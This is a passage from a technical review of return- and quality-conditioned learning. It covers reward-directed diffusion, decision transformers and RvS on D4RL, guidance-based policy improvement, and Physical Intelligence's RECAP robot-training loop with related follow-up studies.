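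Many real labels are also coarse. If a fifth of all texts carry the highest grade, a user can't select more strictly than that fifth, so even an exact label gains at most 1.40 standard deviations. Capping the scale prevents unlimited errors but also hides real differences at the top. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose capped rewards give it no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

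### Reward targets for diffusion models

In the selection model, an ideal imitator finds works with the requested label however rare they are, but a trained model has to learn from limited data what such works look like. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the resulting loss in quality for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps.

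The method starts with a small set of examples that have noisy reward labels and a large set without labels. It fits a reward function to the labelled set, uses that function to label the rest, and trains a diffusion model conditioned on the resulting labels. Fitting one function to many examples averages out much of the noise in individual labels, but any error in the function carries over to all the new labels.

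For the mathematics, they assume that each example consists of D numbers but varies in only d independent directions, with a normal distribution. Reward rises linearly along one direction within this space and can fall when an output leaves it. If the user requests a reward of a, then

a − average reward achieved ≤ reward-learning error + on-support error + off-support error

The reward-learning error comes from the fitted reward function and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labelled examples. The off-support error is the reward lost when outputs stray from the space that contains the real data. The on-support error arises within that space because few training examples have rewards near the target. This error shrinks with the sixth root of the number of unlabelled examples, so halving it requires 64 times as many.

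In a simplified case, the upper bound on the on-support error grows in proportion to the target a while a is below d, and in proportion to a² above d. The guaranteed reward is a minus the errors, so it must eventually fall as a rises. If the errors totaled ca², the guaranteed reward would peak at a = 1/(2c).

This theory allows extrapolation, unlike the coverage theorem for returns. Rewards in this set-up have a standard deviation of at most 1, so the best of a million examples would usually score below 5. With d = 16, the quadratic growth starts only at a target of 16. But this result depends largely on the assumptions, because a linear reward follows the same rule far outside the data as inside them. The guarantee is also weak in practice. If its unstated constant were 1, then with d = 16 and D = 64 the on-support limit would drop below the target only after more than a trillion unlabelled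 examples.

*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) removes the need to estimate a reward function or assume it is smooth. The gap between the requested and achieved reward still depends on how far the target distribution is from the data.

In simulations by Yuan and colleagues with d = 16 and D = 64, the achieved reward rose almost in step with the target at first, then declined at higher targets as outputs moved away from the data, as predicted. They also steered an image generator, Stable Diffusion, with a reward that happened to favour colourful scenes. Higher targets raised the reward that the fitted model predicted, but also widened the gap between the predicted and true reward. The pictures became more vivid, and their quality visibly deteriorated at the highest targets.

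## Decision transformers asked for more than their data contain

Games and simulated robots make it easy to test how a trained network responds to a request for a higher return than any in its data, because a researcher can request different returns and measure what the model achieves. Decision transformers and their simpler relatives mostly achieve roughly the return requested, up to about the best return in the data. Beyond that, performance holds steady in some models and collapses in others.

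### How a request becomes an action

Chen and colleagues write each recorded attempt as one long sequence, in which every step contributes a return-to-go R, a state s and an action a:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, R₃, s₃, a₃, …

If an attempt earned rewards of 1, 0 and 2, its returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2. Each return comes before the action, so the model can use it to predict what the demonstrator did next.

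Learned layers convert each return, state and action into a fixed-length vector, called a token, and add another vector that marks the time step. The most recent K steps, or 3K tokens, then pass through a small GPT-style transformer. Attention lets the transformer use any earlier token when processing each one, and training determines how much weight each earlier token gets. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 for most simulated robots and to 30 or 50 for Atari games.

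During training, the model predicts the action at each step from everything up to the current state. For continuous motor commands, the loss is the squared error, averaged over steps:

(aₜ − predicted aₜ)²

For games with a fixed set of buttons, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the button the demonstrator pressed. Both losses weight bad attempts as much as good ones, and the return only helps the model distinguish between them.

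At run time, the program only subtracts earned rewards from the user's request, so an excessive request stays excessive. Suppose the best recorded attempt earned 90 and the user asks for 110. If the model has collected 85 points with a few steps to go, the remaining request is 25, but the training attempts had hardly anything left to earn at that stage.

### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues compared the decision transformer with plain cloning, which used the same network without the returns, and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a dynamic programming method that keeps its value estimates deliberately low. For each of four Atari games, they used 500,000 steps, or 1% of the experience that an earlier agent recorded while learning to play. A score of 0 means random play, and 100 means the level of a professional gamer.

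| Game | Decision transformer | Plain cloning | Top 10% cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 28.5 | 211.1 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 | 111.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 6.6 | 104.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Adding the return nearly doubled the score on Breakout and helped less on Pong. On Qbert it made no clear difference, and CQL scored almost seven times as high as the decision transformer. Each score is an average of only three training runs, and the decision transformer's Breakout runs had a spread of almost 100 points.

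The history of recent steps mattered even more than the return. When the decision transformer received the return but only the current step, it scored 73.9 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, well below plain cloning with a full history. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history lets the model identify which policy produced the actions, much as Andreas's network identified the type of author partway through an article. The data came from an agent at different stages of learning, so skilled play in the history is itself a quality signal.

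The robot experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded attempts by a simulated runner, hopper and walker. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The "medium" data come from a half-trained policy, the "medium-replay" data from all the attempts recorded while training that policy, and the "medium-expert" data in equal parts from the half-trained policy and an expert. Across these nine datasets, three for each robot, the decision transformer averaged 74.7, CQL 63.9 and plain cloning 46.4.

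The gain depended heavily on the data. Chen and colleagues based their target returns on expert performance, using half of it for the runner. On the medium data, the decision transformer and plain cloning both averaged 61.4. On the medium-expert data, the decision transformer averaged 100.8 and cloning 58.7. Asking for expert-level returns helped when the data included an expert to imitate, but otherwise the model performed like the half-trained policy it had learned from.

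### Comparisons with top-percent cloning

Conditioning might therefore only copy the best attempts. To check, Chen and colleagues trained a model to imitate just the top 10% of steps, ranked by the return of the attempt they came from. On eight robot datasets, this model averaged 56.7, against 54.9 for the decision transformer. On Atari, it did far worse than conditioning, and worse than imitating the whole dataset, probably because a tenth of such a small dataset is only 50,000 steps. The decision transformer could use poor attempts to learn how the game works and still reproduce the better play.

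In another test, the agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second and reach a door in a third. All the training attempts consisted of random actions, which succeeded 3.1% of the time. Trained on 10,000 of these attempts, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a model trained to imitate only the successful ones. Both models succeeded about thirty times as often as random actions, but neither did better than the best demonstrations, which had already reached the door.

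The shortest-path experiment came closer to doing so. Chen and colleagues built a network of 20 points with one-way links, recorded 1,000 random walks of ten steps, and counted each step before the goal as a reward of −1. The highest return from any point then belongs to the shortest path. The model generated its own target at every step by multiplying two quantities:

- the probability it gave to each return, given the walk so far
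- (T + 1 − k)¹⁰, where k is the number of steps to the goal and T, here 10, is the maximum

A one-step path gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of a six-step path, so the model picks a short path unless it assigns that path an extremely low probability. The resulting paths were nearly as short as possible. Most of them appeared whole in a single random walk, but 15.8% joined pieces of different walks. The method resembles Liu and colleagues' method, which also looks for the highest return that the data support at each state. In their other experiments, Chen and colleagues chose the target in advance.

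Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, tested whether any of this requires a transformer. Their network has two layers of 1,024 units and receives only the current state and the requested return, expressed as an average reward per remaining step. They also tuned the cloning baselines as carefully as their own method. The D4RL averages were:

| Method | Random | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
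|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 2.9 | 56.9 | 26.9 | 71.7 |
| Top 10% cloning | 2.6 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 104.3 |
| RvS | 3.8 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 100.0 |
| Decision transformer | 3.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 100.8 |
| CQL | 10.1 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 99.1 |

Top-percent cloning comes within five points of both conditioned models in every column. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for each task and settled on 40 for the random data, but the average score there was 3.8.

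Return was also the wrong signal for some tasks. In a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to do several jobs such as opening a microwave and flipping a switch, the network scored 1.0 when asked for a high return and 54.0 when given a description of the finished kitchen as its goal. Plain cloning scored 51.5. On a kitchen dataset that never showed all the jobs in sequence, the goal-conditioned network scored 60.3, against 51.5 for cloning. A goal carries more information than a single number, which may help the network combine parts of different demonstrations.

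Later comparisons were less favourable to the decision transformer. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that CQL beat the decision transformer on D4RL by 83.6 to 77.5. But when they withheld all reward until the last step of each attempt, CQL fell to 40.8, while the decision transformer fell only to 76.6. CQL has to pass information about a late reward back through every earlier step, whereas a return-to-go already includes it. The decision transformer also never got worse as the researchers added lower-scoring attempts to its training data, but plain cloning did best when trained on only the top 20–40% of attempts.

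That comparison had no top-percent baseline. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) repeated the late-reward test with such a baseline. A small network that cloned the top 10% of attempts averaged 78.2 on D4RL, against 75.4 for the decision transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. Scores varied by about six points between training runs, so the two are roughly level, but the cloning network had half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time.

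Omori and colleagues' explanation is that when all the reward comes at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every step of an attempt, so it only labels the whole attempt as good or bad. A model conditioned on the "good" label should then behave much like one trained to imitate only the good attempts. They also trained a decision transformer on the top 10% of attempts alone, and it scored 72.9, slightly below the one trained on all of them. Including the poor attempts seems to have helped, but not enough for the decision transformer to beat the simpler method.

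### Requests above the best recorded return

Chen and colleagues plotted the return their model earned against the return they requested. The two were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly in Pong and the running and walking tasks. On Seaquest, a submarine game, the model appeared to earn more than the best attempt in its data when asked to.

That exception is doubtful. The paper lists a Seaquest target of 1,450 and describes it as about five times the highest return in the data, so the highest return was about 290. The decision transformer scored 1,129, but plain cloning, which had no target, scored 969. On Qbert, where the same calculation gives a highest return of 500, plain cloning scored 2,464. Cloning only copies the data, so it is very unlikely to score three to five times the highest return in them. The training returns and the final scores were probably on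 different scales. This would happen if each reward was capped at 1 during training, a common practice with Atari games, while the final test used the games' own points.

Even taken at face value, the Seaquest score is poor, only 2.5% of the way from random play to the professional gamer's score of 42,055.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tests this more systematically and describes a typical pattern: the achieved return rises with the requested return, peaks near the highest return in the data and then drops sharply. In the walking task, RvS showed this drop when trained on the replay data, most of which are low-scoring attempts, but held steady on the medium and medium-expert data. The decision transformer stayed level on all three datasets.

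A target return absent from the training data can make RvS, the simple network, perform very badly, but the damage varies greatly from task to task. Nguyen and colleagues gave every model an expert's return as its target, without tuning it. On the runner's replay data, RvS scored −0.4, slightly worse than a random policy, while a decision transformer scored 34.5. Emmons and colleagues had obtained 38.0 with RvS on the same data, using a target of 40. On the hopper's replay data, however, RvS scored 87.7 with the expert target and the decision transformer only 56.4.

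RvS may magnify an excessive request because it divides the remaining target by the number of remaining steps. If the target is 1,000 points too high in a 1,000-step task, the request starts out 1 point per step too high. With 100 steps left, it is 10 points per step too high. The decision transformer's request stays 1,000 points too high throughout.

Capping the request at the highest return in the data can help, but even that return may be too high a request because datasets often contain few examples near it. For RvS on the walker's replay and medium-expert data, requesting the highest return gave the best results of the four requests that Nguyen and colleagues tried. On the medium data, however, requesting 80% of the maximum did better.

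Nguyen and colleagues instead changed the training in two ways. They sorted attempts into 20 groups by return and drew more often from the better groups:

probability of a group ∝ f / (f + λ) × exp(−(r* − r) / κ)

Here f is the group's share of all attempts, r is its average return, and r* is the highest return in the data. λ is 0.01, and κ is the gap between r* and the 90th percentile of returns. The exponential gives more weight to high-return attempts, and the fraction keeps a few rare ones from dominating.

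They also took the attempts in the top 5%, raised their return labels to random values at or above the highest return in the data, and penalised the network for departing from the recorded actions. This trained the network to imitate the best attempts when given a target return higher than any in the data. Together, the two changes raised RvS's average from 64.6 to 76.5 and removed the collapse. They raised the decision transformer's average from 66.7 to 71.9, still below CQL's 80.6.

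When the researchers applied the raised labels to all attempts instead of the top 5%, performance on the walker's replay data fell because the network learned to take mediocre actions when high returns were requested. Evidently, a developer can use added examples to train how a network responds to unseen returns, but Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether it can be made to outperform the data. They report Atari scores far above the best return in the data, but only on Qbert and Seaquest, and with the same targets as Chen and colleagues, so the same doubt about units applies.

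### Why the transformer stays level

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the decision transformer tolerates extreme target returns because it can ignore them. The return has its own token, and attention can give that token little weight while still using the states. In the simple network, the return is input together with the state and affects everything that follows.

To test this, they merged each return and state into a single token. The modified transformer's performance followed the request much more closely and fell quickly once the request went outside the range of the data. The property that made the original robust therefore also made it less responsive. Asking for twice the best return on record has no effect if the model performs just as well when asked for the best return itself.

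The result may also have an explanation that does not involve attention. Chen and colleagues' model turns a return R into the vector R × w + b, where w and b are learned, and then normalises it by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. Once R × w is much larger than b, doubling R barely changes the normalised vector, so the model receives almost the same input for any very large return. If the same vector also encodes the state, a very large return can instead make the state's contribution negligible. Merging the tokens would then cause a collapse whether or not attention had previously given the return little or no weight, so the experiment fits both explanations.

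More recent work suggests that how a model combines the return with the states matters. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the return's separate token and combines the return with the states either before or after the transformer processes them. This shortens the sequence by a third and cuts the transformer's theoretical running time to four-ninths of what it was. On the nine D4RL datasets, the new model averaged 82.6, against 76.2 for the decision transformer. In six tests of a simulated hand that uses a pen, a hammer or a door, it averaged 53.1, against 32.2.

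Wang and colleagues set the hopper's target at 7,200, twice the expert-based target that Chen and colleagues used. Their model, trained on data from the half-trained hopper, scored 99.4, almost an expert's level. Combining the return with the state therefore doesn't necessarily cause a collapse. However, they tried only one target per task, so it is unclear whether the high target helped or a lower one would have worked as well. They also warn that an excessive target reduces performance.

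Their work also suggests a second use for the return. Since the program subtracts each reward as it arrives, a sudden drop in the return-to-go signals that something important has just happened. This seems to matter for the simulated hand, where a small movement can change the reward greatly. The model did best on that task when each state could draw on the whole recent sequence of returns, not just the current one. Part of the benefit of conditioning on returns may therefore come from information about the recent past rather than from how much return the user asked for.

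### Why an unreachable target can still help

According to Wang and colleagues, users generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return. This can make sense even if the model never reaches that target.

In Emmons and colleagues' experiments, the walker's medium-expert data form two clusters, one from the half-trained policy and one from the expert. The network scored about 70 with a target of 100 and about 105 with a target of 110. It could not produce anything between the two clusters, so the target selected one or the other, and only a very high target selected the expert. Someone who tested targets only up to 100 would have badly underestimated the model.

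A high target can also lead the model to a better continuation. Suppose the best complete attempt in the data earned 90. The model is asked for 90 and collects 60 points on the way to a state from which some other attempts earned 50 more. The remaining request is now 30, so the model copies the attempts that earned 30 from there and finishes with 90. If the user had asked for 120, the remaining request would be 60. If the network then treated 60 like 50, the nearest return in the data from that state, it would earn 50 more and finish with 110.

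In this example, the model misses its target but beats every demonstration because the user asked for more. That counts as extrapolation, although the model has only joined pieces of existing attempts. It also has to respond well to a request for 120 at the start, and the data contain no example of how to do that. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' findings on stitching failures suggest that it will often fail.

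More commonly, a high target is a convenient way to ask for the best available behaviour without knowing its return. This works if the network's response levels off near the highest returns in the data. If the response falls instead, users have to find the right target by trial and error in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Emmons and colleagues used four different targets for their D4RL tasks, from 40 to 110, and called choosing a target without such trials an important open problem.

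### Optimistic predictions

One experiment in *Diffusion World Model* (2024) did find an advantage in conditioning on returns absent from the training data, but the conditioned model predicts what happens next rather than choosing actions. This diffusion model takes a state, an action and a target return and generates the next several states and rewards all at once. A separate learning algorithm then uses these predictions to estimate how good each action is and to train a policy.

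In preliminary tests, target returns within the range of the data led to worse performance than targets outside it. The main comparison, on three robot tasks, used only targets outside the range. The policy generally performed well, though it often did not earn the return that the researchers had specified. With the runner's replay data, however, raising the target above 0.4 on the paper's normalised scale made both versions of the method perform worse.

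The suggested explanation is that a high target makes the model predict optimistically what can follow from the current state. Some optimism helps because the half-trained policies in the data often wasted good positions, so predicting what they would typically have done next undervalues those positions. Too much optimism gives the learning algorithm false information. In the thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, which has a chapter on diffusion world models, Ding (2026) notes that the benefits of a world model depend critically on its accuracy.

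This is an exception to the usual pattern, but the policy came from an algorithm that compares the estimated values of actions. Such algorithms can improve on their demonstrators without any target return, so the result does not show an imitator performing better than its data when asked to.

### Larger models and missing actions

Most of these networks were tiny by current standards. Bhargava and colleagues trained a decision transformer with 730,000 parameters on D4RL. They cite a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues of multi-game decision transformers, which learn many Atari games with one model, as evidence that performance improves with the number of parameters. In their own Atari experiments, larger models needed less training, and five times as much data raised the average score 2.5-fold. But better scores do not necessarily mean that models respond better when asked for returns absent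 from their training data, because a larger dataset also contains more good attempts to copy, and a larger model can copy them more accurately.

Size alone may not help when the best action is missing from the data. In *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate this problem from stitching, which only rearranges actions that demonstrators took. Their test has a single state, and an action a earns a reward of 1 − a², so the best action is 0. They removed every action between −0.5 and 0.5 from the training data, so no recorded action earned more than 0.75.

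The decision transformer had little ability to find the missing actions. Replacing the user's target with one predicted by another network, a common way to improve stitching, did not solve the problem. What worked was a critic, a separate network that learns to estimate the reward of each action. The program starts from the decision transformer's action and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the critic's estimate Q:

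new a = a + η × (slope of Q at a)

The number η sets the size of each move. With a perfect critic and η = 0.1, an initial action of 0.6 becomes 0.48 after one move and earns 0.77, more than anything in the data. After five moves it is about 0.2 and earns 0.96. The program then uses whichever of these actions has the highest estimate.

This example is unusually easy because the reward is a smooth curve of one variable, so a critic can estimate the missing values from those on either side. In practice, a critic may be wrong about actions absent from its training data, and moving towards the actions it rates highest tends to favour those it overrates. To limit this, Lin and colleagues train the critic only on recorded actions and adjust the decision transformer's choices only at run time. The adjustment improved performance on D4RL's robot and maze tasks, except in the largest maze.

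## Amplified conditioning and new data in robot learning

Models asked for returns absent from their training data rarely outperform the best demonstrations, so robotics researchers have tried two other ways to get more from conditioning. One is guidance, which amplifies the effect of the quality signal when the model chooses an action. The other is to add new data by letting the robot make new attempts, labeling them and retraining on them.

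### Multiplying the effect of a label

In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) start with recorded actions and a learned estimate of each action's advantage. They label an action good if its advantage is zero or more, and bad otherwise. They then train one network to imitate the actions given the situation and the label, leaving the label blank in a random 10% of cases so that the network can imitate with or without a label.

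The network works like a diffusion model, turning random noise into an action in small steps. At each step the program computes two directions, one with a blank label and one with the label "good", and combines them:

direction = blank + w × (good − blank)

The number w is the guidance weight. A weight of 0 gives plain imitation and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Weights above 1 move the program's choices further in the direction that distinguishes good actions from typical ones. Users can change the weight without retraining. Frans and colleagues call the method CFGRL, after classifier-free guidance, the technique they borrowed from image generation.

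With a perfectly trained network and exact sampling, the actions would follow the distribution

π(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) × f(A(s, a))^w

Here π̂ is the reference policy (the behaviour in the data), A is the advantage, and f(A) is proportional to the probability that an action with advantage A has the good label. The sign ∝ means the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Guidance can amplify a rare action beyond the limit of ordinary conditioning. In the earlier example, where a tenth of attempts earned the requested return, ordinary conditioning could raise a move that demonstrators made once in 1,000 attempts to 1% at most. If that move always earns that return and all other moves are equally likely to earn it, a guidance weight of 2 raises the move to about 9%, and a weight of 3 to about 51%. Moves that demonstrators never make stay at zero, so in theory guidance cannot discover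 new actions.

### Why reweighting improves on the reference policy

Frans and colleagues prove that the reweighted policy earns at least as much on average as the reference policy, provided that f is bounded, never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. The proof begins with a single state. Draw two actions from the reference policy, with advantages A₁ and A₂. Whichever has the higher advantage also has an f at least as high, so

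(A₁ − A₂) × (f(A₁) − f(A₂)) ≥ 0

Averaging over all such pairs gives

E[A × f(A)] ≥ E[A] × E[f(A)]

The reference policy's average advantage is zero by definition, so the right-hand side is zero. Dividing the left-hand side by E[f(A)] gives the new policy's average advantage, which therefore cannot be negative. Whenever f meets the conditions, f^w does too, so the argument holds for every weight.

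The second part extends this to a whole task. Taking one step with the new policy and then returning to the reference policy is at least as good as using the reference policy throughout. Switching each further step to the new policy is also at least as good as not switching it, so using the new policy for the whole task is at least as good as using the reference policy.

Because an advantage is an average, this method avoids the luck problem. In the earlier example, the safe action has an advantage of 0.4 and the gamble has an advantage of −0.4, so asking for a good action selects the safe one.

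However, the guarantee is only that the policy will do no worse than the average of its data, which does not imply that a weight of 3 is better than a weight of 1. It also assumes true advantages and exact sampling, while in practice the advantages are estimates and combining two directions at each step only approximates the formula. Each advantage assumes that the reference policy takes over after the action, so guidance provides one round of improvement, which can stop well short of the best possible policy.

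With a yes/no label, the weight should not matter, because f is either 0 or 1 and raising it to any positive power changes nothing. Frans and colleagues note this but found that changing the weight still improved performance, probably because the network learns a blurred boundary between good and bad actions. Clearly good actions are then more strongly associated with the label than borderline ones, so a higher weight favours them.

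### What guidance achieved in simulation

Frans and colleagues first compared methods that used the same learned value estimates and differed only in how they turned those estimates into a policy. The closest rival to guidance was advantage-weighted regression, which gives high-advantage actions more influence during training. On eight robot-arm tasks, guidance had the highest success rate on seven and tied on the other. On one, it succeeded 50.0% of the time, against 15.6% for the best rival. On nine other tasks, it came first on four, tied on one and lost on four. In a large maze, it scored 75.0%, while the best rival scored 98.3%.

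In a second set of experiments, the label was a goal that the recorded attempt later reached, so the method needed no value function. Here f measures how likely an action is to lead to the goal, and because it varies by degrees, the weight matters in theory as well as in practice. Compared with ordinary goal conditioning using the same kind of network, a fixed weight of 3 raised the success rate on 17 of 24 tasks, lowered it on three and left four unchanged. Success rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% in a block-moving task that relied on camera images.

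The gains were often larger when one network chose intermediate goals and another pursued them. A simulated humanoid's success in a medium-sized maze rose from 23% to 64%, although a simpler agent's success in a large maze fell from 75% to 57%. The theorem does not predict these gains, because it only guarantees an improvement over imitation without a goal. The experiments also compared guidance with other training methods, so they do not show whether it outperformed the best demonstrations.

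Performance generally rose with the weight, but on some tasks it fell once the weight passed a certain point, probably because the policy had moved too far from its data. That point varied by task. Training one network on both the labelled and blank cases also worked better than training a separate network for each, which suggests that what the network learns from ordinary behaviour helps it respond to amplified requests.

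### RECAP, a loop of practice and relabelling

Frans and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP, which uses similar labels on real robots and repeatedly adds new data. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) apply RECAP to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

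Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's own account of the work, explains why demonstrations alone are not enough. A robot that makes a small mistake ends up in a situation slightly unlike any in its data, where it is more likely to make a bigger one. New attempts provide data about exactly these situations, but simply imitating them would teach the robot to repeat its mistakes. RECAP therefore labels the new data before using them:

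1. Developers pretrain the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with advantage labels. They then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target task, all labelled positive.
2. The robot attempts the task. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
3. A separate network, the value function, learns from all the task data so far to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as having a very low value.
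4. The program uses these predictions to label each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label.
5. Developers retrain the robot's model on all the task data with the new labels, starting again from the pretrained version, and return to step 2.

To estimate an advantage during this loop, the program compares predictions 50 steps apart, which is one second of movement. Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps at first and 330 a second later. The robot used 50 steps but got 70 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is +20. If the second prediction is 380 instead, the advantage is −30. The value function can identify a bad grip as the mistake even if the failure it causes comes much later.

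Frans and colleagues set the threshold for a good action at zero and adjusted the guidance weight. Amin and colleagues mainly adjusted the threshold, usually so that about 40% of the robot's new attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations led to reliable but slow policies, they labelled only about 10% of the data positive. They warn that high guidance weights can push actions to the edge of what the model has learned and produce overly aggressive motions. They used a weight of 1 by default and moderate values, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where useful.

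### Results on laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues presented the work at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. Their tasks were folding T-shirts and shorts, folding more varied laundry, making a double espresso with a commercial machine, and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. They measured success rates and throughput (successful completions per hour). The baselines included earlier models trained without RECAP, the new model after pretraining, and the new model after fine-tuning on task demonstrations.

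Compared with that last baseline, adding the robot's own experience more than doubled throughput on the varied laundry and espresso tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. It also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

On the box task, throughput fell after the first round of new data, then rose to about twice its starting level after the second. Each round included 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human interventions.

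Physical Intelligence describes the resulting policy as better than the data it was trained on. This is fair if it means better than the average of the data, which include many of the robot's own failures. But the experiments compare the model with earlier models, not with the people who operated the robots. Amin and colleagues describe its speed on T-shirts and shorts as close to that of the expert operators, so the evidence supports performance near the best demonstrations more clearly than performance beyond them.

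### Corrections and the choice of training method

RECAP combines an advantage label with a value function, human corrections and new attempts, and the headline results do not separate their effects. The T-shirt and shorts task provides the clearest evidence about corrections because it used none, and throughput still rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each. The two tasks on which throughput more than doubled were varied laundry, with 287 corrected episodes, and espresso, with 429. Corrections may have contributed to these larger gains, but the tasks also differed in how much room they left for improvement.

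Another test targeted a single mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text describes this as learning without human interventions, but its appendix lists hundreds of correction episodes for the same experiment, so the result is weak evidence that corrections are unnecessary.

Amin and colleagues also trained two alternatives to RECAP on the robot data from the T-shirt and shorts task, one using advantage-weighted regression and the other using a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that directly makes high-advantage actions more likely. RECAP had by far the highest throughput, but the alternatives started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so some of the difference may come from pretraining.

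### How much the label adds

*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems with labels: they can be wrong, and they can have too little influence on the model. RECAP's usual procedure predicts two values, subtracts one from the other and applies a threshold, so small prediction errors can flip a label. ALIGN instead trains a classifier to predict directly, from two moments in an attempt, whether the robot made enough progress between them.

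ALIGN also changes how the label enters the model. It feeds the label into every layer of the part that generates actions, whereas RECAP puts it in the text prompt, where it must pass through the language part of the network before it can affect movement.

The training data for each task consisted of 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 that contained deliberate mistakes and recoveries. Each policy then made 30 attempts:

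| Training method | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, ordinary demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Plain imitation, all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style labels in the prompt | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN's labels in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's labels in the action network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The pattern suggests that better labels and a more direct connection both help. But with 30 attempts the margins of error are wide, and the 95% interval for the 70% result runs from 52% to 83%. Wang and colleagues caution that their results do not establish separate benefits from the two changes.

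The ALIGN experiments also include the comparison with filtered imitation that is missing from the RECAP experiments. On a task that involved opening a wardrobe door, plain imitation of all the demonstrations succeeded in 34% of 50 attempts. Using ALIGN's classifier to discard the worst 5.7% of the data raised this to 76%, and conditioning on the labels instead raised it to 86%. Most of the gain therefore came from identifying bad actions. The last ten points are only five extra successes in 50, which could easily be chance. However, the conditioned policy also finished faster, in 43 seconds on average instead of 51.

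In the same task, conditioning on RECAP-style labels reached only 64%, even with ALIGN's direct connection to the action network. This was worse than filtering with the better labels.

A better value function can also improve performance without new robot data. *SimPT* (2026) notes that RECAP's value function labels the same attempts it was trained on, so it can memorise their outcomes instead of learning to judge them. With a refined value function that addresses this problem and smooths out brief fluctuations, the robot plugged in an Ethernet cable in 24 of 25 attempts, compared with 18 for standard RECAP. Both versions were trained on the same 1,672 attempts.

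Labels do not always help. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a simulated arm to move a chess king between named squares. They added a policy's own attempts to the original demonstrations, using 1,000 of each in one experiment and 10,000 of each in another. Neither filtering nor RECAP-style labels did measurably better than imitating the demonstrations alone.

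The model did respond to the label, succeeding 30% of the time when conditioned on positive advantage, 26% without a label and 24% when conditioned on negative advantage. A guidance weight of 1.5 gave 31%, within the margin of error of ordinary conditioning, but a weight of 2.5 lowered success to 23%. The label could separate better actions from worse ones without making the new attempts more useful than the original demonstrations.

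Kripner and Straka tried only one round of new data in each experiment and left out RECAP's labelled pretraining. They replaced human corrections with an automatic coach, which gave no consistent benefit either. Their scripted demonstrator succeeded 93% of the time, so a much weaker policy may have added little. Their result suggests that a quality label and some extra practice are not enough to produce RECAP's gains, though it does not contradict those gains.

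Physical Intelligence has continued to use quality signals. The company says its April 2026 model, *π0.7*, accepts information about speed and quality alongside instructions.

### When repeated rounds go further than guidance

For a single decision, collecting new data can have exactly the same effect as raising the guidance weight. If a policy proportional to π̂ × f collects a new dataset, the next policy conditioned on the same label is proportional to π̂ × f². In the choice between the safe action and the gamble, one round of conditioning on Russo's success label gave an average return of 0.82. A second round raises it to 0.89, as would a guidance weight of 2 with no new data.

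In longer tasks, repeated rounds of data collection can exceed the best demonstration in ways that ideal guidance on fixed data cannot. A robot that has learned to grip a cup properly will reach situations that its demonstrations rarely covered, and new attempts show which actions work there. With this new data, the value function can estimate how good each action is given what the improved policy will do next. Random variation may also produce useful actions that no demonstrator took. The potential to exceed the best demonstration is one reason repeated rounds matter for safety.

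Fresh data can help with or without an advantage label. *SOP* (2026) describes a fleet of robots that continually sends new attempts to a shared learner and receives updated policies. Its developers tested this system with RECAP and with a method that learns from human corrections without advantage labels. Both methods did better than their ordinary versions, often at least doubling their success rate.

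How robots collect data also matters. In SimPT's simulated tasks, a more structured collection method raised RECAP's average success rate from 66.6% to 76.5%.

Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ExToken*, found that a simulated robot's attempts grew steadily more alike during reinforcement learning, and that its performance levelled off early. In a separate test, training on the most varied 512 of 1,024 attempts worked about as well as training on all of them, and much better than training on only 512 collected in the usual way.

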